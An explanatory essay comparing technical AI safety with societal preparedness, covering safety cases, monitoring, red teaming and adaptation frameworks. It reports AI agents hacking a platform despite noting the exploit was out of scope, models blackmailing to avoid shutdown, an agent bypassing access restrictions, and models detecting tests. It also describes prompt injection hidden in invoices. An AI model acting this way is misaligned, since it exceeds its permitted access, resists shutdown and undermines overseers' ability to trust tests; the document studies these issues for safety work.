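# Preparing society for transformative AI and making AI systems safe: how the two tasks differ and overlap

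## Two tasks: making AI behave as intended and preparing society for it

People who want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well work on two tasks. Technical safety is work on an AI system, and on the controls around it, to make it behave as intended. Societal preparedness is work on everything outside the system, including laws, banks, schools, hospitals and people's email habits, so that society can withstand, steer and benefit from what AI does. Even when an AI system works perfectly, society may be unable to cope with it or make good use of it.

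### The main terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out the term in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He deliberately defined the term by the AI's effects, so an AI need not think like a human, or match humans at most things, to qualify. Systems able to do the work that earns more than half of the world's wages, at about the same cost, would probably count. So would a surveillance technology powerful enough to drive such a transition by itself.

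Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the term "transformative AI" describes. To correct this, Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those that followed the Black Death or the two world wars. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, and adds that no such transformation has happened yet.

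An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what people intend it to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says these people may be the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. An aligned system can still fail if it lacks the ability to do the task well.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, for instance by making a fake nude picture of a classmate. A safeguard is a technical measure that stops a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful action, such as a filter that blocks the request for that picture. Safeguards are weakest in open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and alter. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a small team with its own copy can often remove the safeguards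 cheaply. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability to more users, developers and uses. Falling costs drive much of it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price.

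At the end of 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents that plan, use software tools and complete long jobs with little supervision. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That figure is already out of date, as agents now often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Casper and colleagues report that models beat PhD-level experts on some biology and chemistry tests, and new models have abruptly raised the number of known security holes in some critical software more than tenfold. Developers also use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. Making AI systems behave well has been harder than making them capable. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*,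 quotes one agent that wrote "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but then continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

### Four combinations

An AI system may or may not behave as intended, and the society around it may or may not be ready for it. All four combinations can occur even in a part of society as small as an accounts office.

| | Society is prepared | Society is not prepared |
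|---|---|---|
| **The system behaves as intended** | An AI agent pays a firm's suppliers correctly. The clerks who used to do this have retrained for other work, and everyone knows who answers for a wrong payment. | An AI assistant writes a polite business letter for anyone who asks. A fraudster asks for one that announces a supplier's new bank details. The firm's staff pay without ringing the supplier. |
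| **The system misbehaves** | The agent obeys an order that somebody hid in the text of an invoice, and tries to send money to a stranger. A second person has to approve large payments, and stops this one. | The agent obeys the same hidden order. Nobody checks, the bank has no procedure for such a case, and the firm discovers the loss at the end of the quarter. |

Fixing the fault in the bottom row is a job for machine-learning engineers. They can train the model to treat the text of an invoice as information and never as instructions, test that training with their own attacks before release, and run a monitor on the agent's actions. The developer pays for this work, and one repair can reach every customer at once.

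None of it does much about the fraudster's letter. The assistant wrote an ordinary business letter, and a filter that blocked every letter about new bank details would block the honest ones too. Ordinary precautions help more. For a similar case, in which a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails, Bernardi and colleagues suggest staff training, software that warns of suspicious messages, and a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. Managers, bank regulators and police officers do this work, and thousands of firms have to pay for it separately every year.

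The second approver in the bottom-left cell also has to be paid, and doesn't fix the agent, which will obey the next hidden order just as readily. Someone still has to report the near miss to the developer. In the bottom-right cell, insurers, lawyers and whoever can restore the accounts respond first, and both kinds of prevention still have to be done afterward. Even in the cell where both tasks succeed, retraining the clerks costs money.

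The money is scarce where the benefit is spread thin. Bengio and colleagues observe that resilience helps everybody a little, so each firm or agency tends to spend too little on it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded seed grants worth up to £4 million in total to projects that protect societal systems. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. (This compares preparedness with the whole industry, not with technical safety, which is also a small part of that industry.)

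Two examples show why it matters which cell a problem sits in. Casper and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature for child sexual abuse material and "nudification", the making of fake nude images. The main gaps there are common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove from a model. The science is missing for models that can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so more research funding would help a lot with that problem but less with abusive images.

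The table has two weaknesses, because its rows depend on whose intention counts and when. If the developer had meant the assistant to refuse fraudsters, the letter would be a failure of the system, and the example would move to the bottom row. Großmann warns that if nobody fixes the intention beforehand, people can describe almost any harm afterwards as "unintended", and "misalignment" comes to mean whatever went wrong. He borrows a sensible remedy from negligence law, which is to judge a system against what its makers and users intended and could have known at the time.

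The columns are a matter of degree. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats them this way in assessing how much risk is too much. Exposure depends on where a model runs, who threatens to use it and what it enables them to do, while the resilience of the receiving society determines how much exposure that society can absorb. The same model, unchanged, can therefore be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another, or unacceptable now and acceptable in three years.

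### Where the distinction comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is fairly clearly the founding document of the engineering task. It discusses accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to move the discussion away from speculation about superintelligence towards problems that researchers could run experiments on.

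"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. First, the designer may give the robot the wrong objective. The robot might then knock over a vase because that route is quicker, or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. Second, the designer may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, for example, but nobody has time to rule on every object. Third, the robot may learn the wrong behaviour even when the objective is right. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits that were fine in an office onto a factory floor, where they could be dangerous.

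In each of these cases the remedy is to build a better robot, without changing the office. Near the end of the paper, a section on related efforts has short entries on privacy, fairness, security, abuse (which most people now call misuse), transparency and policy. The policy entry is about how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning, so one line of the list covers more or less all of societal preparedness. Amodei and colleagues said that they strongly supported such work and that it overlapped with their own, but they left it to others. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), matched three of the accident categories to real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that the original scheme did not cover.

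Two years after the accidents paper, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, approached the distinction from the governance side. In *AI Governance* (2018), he assigned the technical questions of how people build AI to AI safety, and the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it to AI governance. He added in a footnote that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work needed to build beneficial AI.

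That is a strong claim, and the agenda does not fully support it. Dafoe divides governance research into three clusters, which he compares to planning a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on politics covers what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another, and research on ideal governance draws up the master plan. AI safety, supposedly the other half of the field, is a chapter in the technical cluster. Dafoe also lists four sources of catastrophe: entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values, and the slow loss of values to competition. Only the misaligned AI is an engineering failure in the ordinary sense, and he thinks even that is much more likely if laboratories and countries are racing each other.

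The people who drew these distinctions knew one another. Karnofsky names Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the accidents paper with three others, as the technical advisers he had talked to most about transformative AI. Dafoe cites that paper when he introduces AI safety, and thanks both Amodei and Karnofsky. So the split looks more like a division of labour within a small circle than a discovery about AI, and it reflects the circle's interests. Dafoe's governance is chiefly about those who build and deploy advanced AI and the states that compete over it, and the accounts office hardly figures in it. Bernardi and colleagues complained in 2024 that work on the risks of more advanced AI had concentrated on which capabilities exist and who gets them, and had neglected adaptation, which means adjusting the rest of society without changing the capabilities or their spread.

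### Words that change their meaning

Writers use the same few words for different tasks, "safety" most of all. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) collects several definitions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, uses the term for machine-learning research into the causes of unintended behaviour, which is close to the accidents paper's usage. Wikipedia's entry adds misuse and any other harmful consequence. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction, so their definition includes misuse, which was a neighbouring topic in 2016. Casper and colleagues cover only technical safety research and exclude policy research. Yet their 2026 edition makes societal resilience one of its four pillars, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience there includes measures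 such as screening commercial DNA orders.

The meaning of "alignment" also varies. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) uses "system alignment" for making a system's behaviour predictable and "context alignment" for matching the system to a suitable setting, so the word comes close to covering both tasks.

The word "preparedness" can refer to either task. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he works on "AGI preparedness", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI as good as humans. He uses the term for work on the challenges that very fast technological change would bring, especially neglected ones that might matter as much as AI seizing power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, is mainly about testing and safeguarding the company's own models.

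The term "resilience" causes a more practical problem because its definitions vary. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) defines it as communities' ability to cope with outside stresses, and notes that the definition is disputed. Bengio and colleagues use two definitions in one report. Their glossary defines resilience as the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks, while their chapter on the subject adds the ability to resist them, which brings in measures that prevent attacks, such as stronger log-ins. Anyone adding up what the world spends on resilience has to choose a definition, and the choice can greatly change the total. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has pledged $25 billion to causes that include "technical solutions to AI resilience", but that label alone does not show which of the two tasks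 the money will pay for.

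## What technical safety engineering covers

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers. Its engineers write down what the agent should do, train it to do that, and test whether it does. They then add safeguards and monitors, and use all the evidence to argue that the agent is safe enough to release. They usually repeat some of these steps, because when the agent fails a test they have to retrain it and sometimes rewrite the description of what it should do.

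*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in more than a hundred pages. The paper, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, focuses on an AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

### From a written intention to a release decision

For the payment agent, the intention might be to pay an invoice only if it matches an order, and to ask a person before sending money to a new account. Shah and colleagues suggest rules that would suit almost any agent, such as checking with the user before an important, irreversible step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a much broader document, called a constitution, about how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a model on it. Broad principles cover cases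 that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to check than narrow rules because two honest readers may disagree about whether the agent broke a principle.

During training, a person or another model has to judge which of the agent's answers are good, and engineers adjust the agent to give more answers like those. Judging gets hard once the agent is better at the task than the judge, as when a person tries to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help the judge. Two copies of a model each look for flaws in the other's answers, so if one answer contains an error that the judge would miss, the other copy can explain it. But even a perfect judge sees only the training cases, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. So engineers also search for inputs that make it fail, such as the invoices with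 hidden instructions, and train on those.

Tests measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. To measure capabilities, developers set tasks that stand in for a dangerous skill and decide in advance what score will require them to add protections. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, then tries to get past those protections. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the red team, so Shah and colleagues propose giving the team some advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, and keeping it separate from the people who built them. Tendencies are harder to measure, because the test has to resemble a situation in which the model might really misbehave. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates work inside an AI company for this purpose.

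The safeguards have to deal with two possible adversaries, the user and the model itself. To guard against a hostile user, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit the riskiest abilities to vetted customers, and protect the model's parameters from theft. For a hostile model, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model like an untrusted employee. Developers restrict its permissions, run it in an isolated environment, and log what it does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that uses more. Shah and colleagues warn that if engineers also use the monitor's verdicts to train the model, it may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

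Progress on these two fronts has been uneven. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next. That is about a 40-fold improvement, although the testers still found some way round the rules of every system they tested. Defences against the model itself seem to be getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

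The last step is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four ways to argue that a model will not cause severe harm through misalignment:

- **Inability.** The model could not do severe harm even if it tried.
- **Supervision.** It might try, but the developer would notice and stop it in time.
- **Incentives.** The training rewarded the intended goal, so the model should be pursuing that goal.
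- **Understanding.** Engineers know the inside of the model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe.

In April 2025, they thought the argument from inability was right for the models of the day but might soon stop applying. For computer attacks it more or less has, now that agents have broken into real systems. The argument from incentives requires showing that training covered enough situations, which nobody knows how to do, and they considered the argument from understanding far off. Safety arguments therefore have to rely mostly on supervision, at a time when Taylor and colleagues find that the conditions supervision depends on are weakening.

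Companies do write documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, begins with a threat model and the pathways to harm. It then explains how the company assessed the risk and presents the evidence, including experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and the new model's ability to keep secrets. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that such risk reports come out every three to six months and that each new model is released with a description. A document about the model can cover only some of the risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

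### Where Google DeepMind drew the line

Shah and colleagues sort the ways AI can do harm into four classes and work on two of them. The examples below illustrate these classes on a small scale, using the accounts office.

| Class of risk | What goes wrong | Example | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system do harm that the developer did not want. | A fraudster orders a letter with false bank details. | Yes |
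| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that the developer did not want. | The agent hides a failed payment from the person checking its work. | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing it. | The agent misreads a date and pays an invoice twice. | No |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems together cause a harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented. | Firms drop their human approvers one after another, because competitors who did so are cheaper. | No |

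Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" (second row) so broadly that even a bias the model picked up in training counts. Their definition of misalignment is still narrower than the failure to do what people intend, because it leaves out innocent errors and refers only to the developer's intention.

Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work on AI mistakes because, unlike misuse and misalignment, mistakes involve no adversary looking for ways around the safeguards. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Good testing, gradual release, automatic checks on the agent's actions and a refusal to use AI where the stakes are extreme should all help. They point out that practices like these have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. That comparison somewhat understates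 the risk, because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, whereas human operators' mistakes tend to vary.

The reason for leaving out structural risks is better, since each risk tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a single AI developer is badly placed to supply. Shah and colleagues therefore acknowledge that technical work is "only half of the picture" and that governance is "equally if not more important". Even their work on misuse depends on governance, because if one developer protects its model and a rival does not, an attacker can use the rival's.

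The paper also covers only severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole. For lesser harms, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a product in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. That approach doesn't work for catastrophes. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because a test could itself have caused the disaster. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes almost everything that could happen in one accounts office.

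Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's authors, wrote in 2018 that safety and governance could serve as exclusive and exhaustive categories. The paper warns that its own classes of risk are neither. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. One of the technical measures against misuse is also a form of societal preparedness, using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly so that an attacker who gets hold of a dangerous capability can do less with it.

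### How well the training works

The best-documented success of 2026 began with a failure that Anthropic found in 2025. When it put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues traced this behaviour in Anthropic's own models largely to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat, while in the dilemmas the model worked as an agent with tools. Without relevant training, the model apparently acted as an AI in a dramatic story usually would.

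The researchers ran many of their experiments on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, using three scenarios that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before further training, it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of the assistant refusing to do wrong in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this text, about 85 million tokens (pieces of words), lowered it to about 1%.

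Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on examples that looked much less relevant, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each draft answer to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

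These effects are large, and it is encouraging that advice to users changed how the model itself acted. But the same work shows that a test score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, yet it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their best methods work, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating.

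Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic assessment of alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues found one kind of training that carries over after trying several that carried over much less well. Engineers cannot yet tell in advance how well a new method will carry over.

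Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found some evidence to the contrary in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could see whether a change had helped. The poor generalisation that worries Lindsey matters most for faults that have no benchmark yet.

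Such cases also keep appearing outside the tests. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The company found minimal real-world harm. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) called most models at the time "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes alignment as "not solved".

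### What a clean test leaves over

Suppose the payment agent never fails in 3,000 independent trials before release. The developer would still want to know how often it could fail in use.

If the agent fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. The usual way to get a limit with 95% confidence is to find the *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

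(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 3000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/3000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*.

If customers use the agent 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

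The trials also have to be independent, which they often aren't in real tests. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated audit of 2,300 sessions built on about 1,150 scenarios. If all 2,300 sessions had been independent and free of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.13%. But if the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, running each one twice adds no information, and the limit is 0.26%, or 26,000 failures a day at the same level of use.

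A bigger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If one use in twenty is unlike anything in the test set, and the agent fails in a tenth of those, it will fail 50,000 times a day despite having passed every test. Running another million tests of the same kind would not reveal these failures.

The assumption can also fail because the model can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common and could leave dangerous capabilities undetected. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's figure for the earlier Mythos Preview was about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss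 of Control Risk*, but it came from a different test, so the two figures do not show a trend.

A model that considers whether it is in a test may behave just as well outside one, but its clean record isn't enough to show this, just as a driver who slows down only for speed cameras can have a clean record. If the model's behaviour depends on whether it concludes that it is in a test, the 3,000 trials measure only how it behaves in tests, and the 0.1% limit cannot be applied to the other 10 million occasions.

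Release solves the problem of realism, because every use is then real. The developer gets 10 million trials on the first day alone, and a failure rate of 0.1% would soon be obvious if somebody could recognise the failures. The developer depends on its monitors and customers to recognise them.

### What the engineers hold fixed

The calculation assumes a fixed population of users, whose requests the tests are meant to imitate. In the accounts office, people will change their behavior as soon as the agent arrives. Clerks who have watched it pay 500 invoices correctly will probably read the next one less carefully, and fraudsters will find out which invoices get through. The calculation also assumes that institutions stay the same. The same 10,000 wrong payments are a nuisance if a second person approves each large one and the bank can reverse it, but a disaster for some firms without those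 safeguards. The agent's failure rate doesn't reflect these changes in behavior or differences in safeguards.

The engineers also take it as settled whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by what the developer wanted, so a system that faithfully carried out a developer's harmful aims would count as neither. Success at alignment may make the user's intentions matter more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment need not do so in principle.

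Shah and colleagues write that, apart from extreme cases, society and not Google DeepMind should decide which harms are severe, based on how much risk society will tolerate. Developers need some such judgment to complete a safety case, because 10,000 failures a day may be acceptable in an agent that drafts letters but not in one that moves money.

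## What societal preparedness covers

Preparing society for AI means assuming that a capability exists, that it has spread, and that some of its uses will go badly, then looking for anything else that could be changed. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation. Engineers, by contrast, treat society as fixed and change the AI system.

### From a new capability to the harm it causes

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new AI capability to the harm it causes into five steps. The table applies these steps to the fraudster's letter from the accounts office.

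| Link | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Development** | A company trains a model that writes convincing business letters. | The company trains the model to refuse suspicious requests. |
| **Diffusion** | Fraudsters get access to the model along with everyone else. | The company releases the model in stages and closes the accounts of customers who break its rules. |
| **Use** | A fraudster sends the letter to thousands of firms. | *Avoidance:* firms stop publishing the names of their accounts staff, and the police catch more fraudsters. |
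| **Initial harm** | A clerk believes the letter and pays. | *Defence:* a filter flags the letter, or the clerk rings the supplier. |
| **Impact** | The firm cannot pay its wages. | *Remedy:* the bank recovers some of the money. |

Measures at the first two links are capability-modifying interventions, because they change what AI can do or who can get it. They include most of the safeguards that engineers build. Avoidance, defence and remedy are adaptation interventions.

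Avoidance works either by making a harmful act harder or by making its consequences worse for whoever commits it, which military strategists call deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. A prison sentence comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because fear of it deters people beforehand. They classify every measure by the link it protects, regardless of when someone sets it up. In their phishing example, a criminal steals documents from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state. One remedy is to plant false documents on the company's servers. The company has to do this before the theft, but the false documents make the stolen files less useful to the buyer rather than preventing the theft.

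The framework also covers harm that nobody intends. Companies, governments and armies might hand over one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper or seems better, until no human can effectively oversee the important ones. To avoid this, regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. As a defence, the law could require a human to approve certain decisions. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI system from a decision-making role, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as prompts for brainstorming and don't claim that they would work.

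Their suggested defences against losing control of AI include spending heavily on making AI systems act as people wish, even where humans cannot supervise them. This suggestion fits the framework badly because it is alignment research, which changes the AI itself.

### Why safeguards alone fall short

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on safeguards alone. First, some developers leave them out, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. The French company Mistral, for example, released some models without them so that users could "test and refine moderation". Even if some countries made safeguards compulsory, others probably would not. Second, users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model or find a jailbreak for a closed one. Third, a developer can lose control over who has its model, as Meta did when Llama leaked online a week after the company had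 offered it to researchers on request.

The argument from jailbreaks is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because AISI's testers now need hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak. This progress matters little for open-weight models, whose users don't need a jailbreak.

Safeguards that work can also hinder legitimate users. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, the model becomes less helpful to would-be bioterrorists, but also to students and to scientists working on vaccines. Adaptation can often be more selective. For example, a laboratory can check who is ordering dangerous DNA without stopping anyone from learning biology.

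Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches with climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means living with the warming that happens anyway. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language version by one of the paper's authors, gives flood defences and a change of crops as examples of adaptation. The paper cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the claim that adaptation receives 27% of total climate finance. The OECD report concerns the $100 billion a year that rich countries promised to poorer ones, so the figure probably describes that money and not the world's whole climate spending. AI could need a quite different division of funding between mitigation and adaptation.

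The blog version also uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. So did crumple zones, seat belts and airbags, but these are parts of the car, and their nearest equivalent in AI would often be a safeguard in the model. Road safety is therefore a better precedent for doing both tasks than for adaptation alone. Bernardi and colleagues would probably agree, since they worry that readers might take their paper as a reason to neglect safeguards, and they warn developers not to use society's adaptation to justify risky releases.

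### Ten thousand fraudulent emails

A small calculation shows how the measures combine. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose fraudsters use an AI model to send 10,000 spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages written for a particular recipient. If 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, the total loss is

10,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $10 million.

Now suppose that safeguards on the model halve the number of messages. Suppose also that better filters and a rule that clerks must phone the supplier cut the success rate to 0.5%, and that banks recover half of each stolen payment.

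| Measures in place | Messages | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Safeguards only | 5,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Defence and remedy only | 10,000 | 0.5% | $25,000 | $1,250,000 |
| All three | 5,000 | 0.5% | $25,000 | $625,000 |

Together, the measures cut the loss from $10 million to $625,000. If the fraudsters then switch to a model with no safeguards, the number of messages returns to 10,000 and the loss doubles to $1.25 million. If society had relied on safeguards alone, the switch would have brought the loss back to $10 million.

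The value of each measure depends on the others. Safeguards save $5 million on their own but only $625,000 when defence and remedy already work. Anyone deciding where to spend the next dollar therefore needs to know what the banks and firms are already doing, and AI developers usually don't know this.

The kind of remedy also matters, because some remedies reduce society's total loss while others only shift it from the victim to other people. A bank that freezes a transfer takes the money back from the thief. If an insurer pays the victim the same amount instead, the thief keeps the money and other policyholders cover the payment through their premiums. Spreading the loss this way can still prevent bankruptcies.

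### Where the multiplication misleads

The calculation treats the measures as independent, so it assumes safeguards stop a random half of the messages, but they would probably stop the clumsier half. Suppose 0.2% of clumsy messages and 0.8% of skilled ones succeed against the firms' defences, which keeps the average at 0.5%. If safeguards stop all the clumsy messages and none of the skilled ones, 5,000 skilled messages remain and 40 of them succeed. The loss is then $1 million rather than $625,000, because the blocked messages were the ones least likely to succeed.

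Defences may also fail together if they depend on the same thing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. If a firm's email filter, its telephone system and its bank's fraud desk all run on one cloud service, an attack on that service could disable all three.

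In other emergencies, each measure can be useless without the rest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, looked at what a government would need in various AI crises. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, they rated 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable, meaning that a gap in any one would ruin the response. If a government had an independent 90% chance of getting each of the 12 right, it would have only a 28% chance of getting them all right (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). The figure of 12 is not very reliable, because this was a small pilot in which the team assigned its own ratings. But the general point is sound, since the power to order a data centre to shut down is of little use to a government that can't find out which data centre the AI is running on.

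The multiplication is least useful when harm is irreversible. It gives an average loss, which makes sense for fraud because most firms survive a bad payment. With all three measures in place, 25 of the 5,000 messages still succeed. If each success released a virus instead of stealing a payment, cutting the number from 200 to 25 would help little, because one release might be enough to cause irreversible harm. The chance that all 5,000 attempts fail is (1 − 0.005)^5000, or less than one in ten billion. For such harms, society has to reduce the number of attempts or the success rate by a factor of thousands, and a remedy may come too late to matter.

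Harm can also become irreversible gradually. Bernardi and colleagues describe how a large disruption of the labour market could lead to mass discontent and then political instability, which would be much harder to deal with than the first job losses. A remedy that would have greatly reduced the harm early on might do almost nothing a few years later.

### Adaptation as a repeated cycle

Even a good calculation goes out of date. Fraudsters who learn that clerks ring the supplier may start to fake the supplier's voice. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps:

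1. Identify and assess the risks that advanced AI introduces or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

The last step leads back to the first, because measuring the results reveals the risks that remain. In this framework, resilience is society's capacity to keep running this cycle. So a country with excellent email filters but nobody watching for new kinds of fraud is well adapted for now but not resilient.

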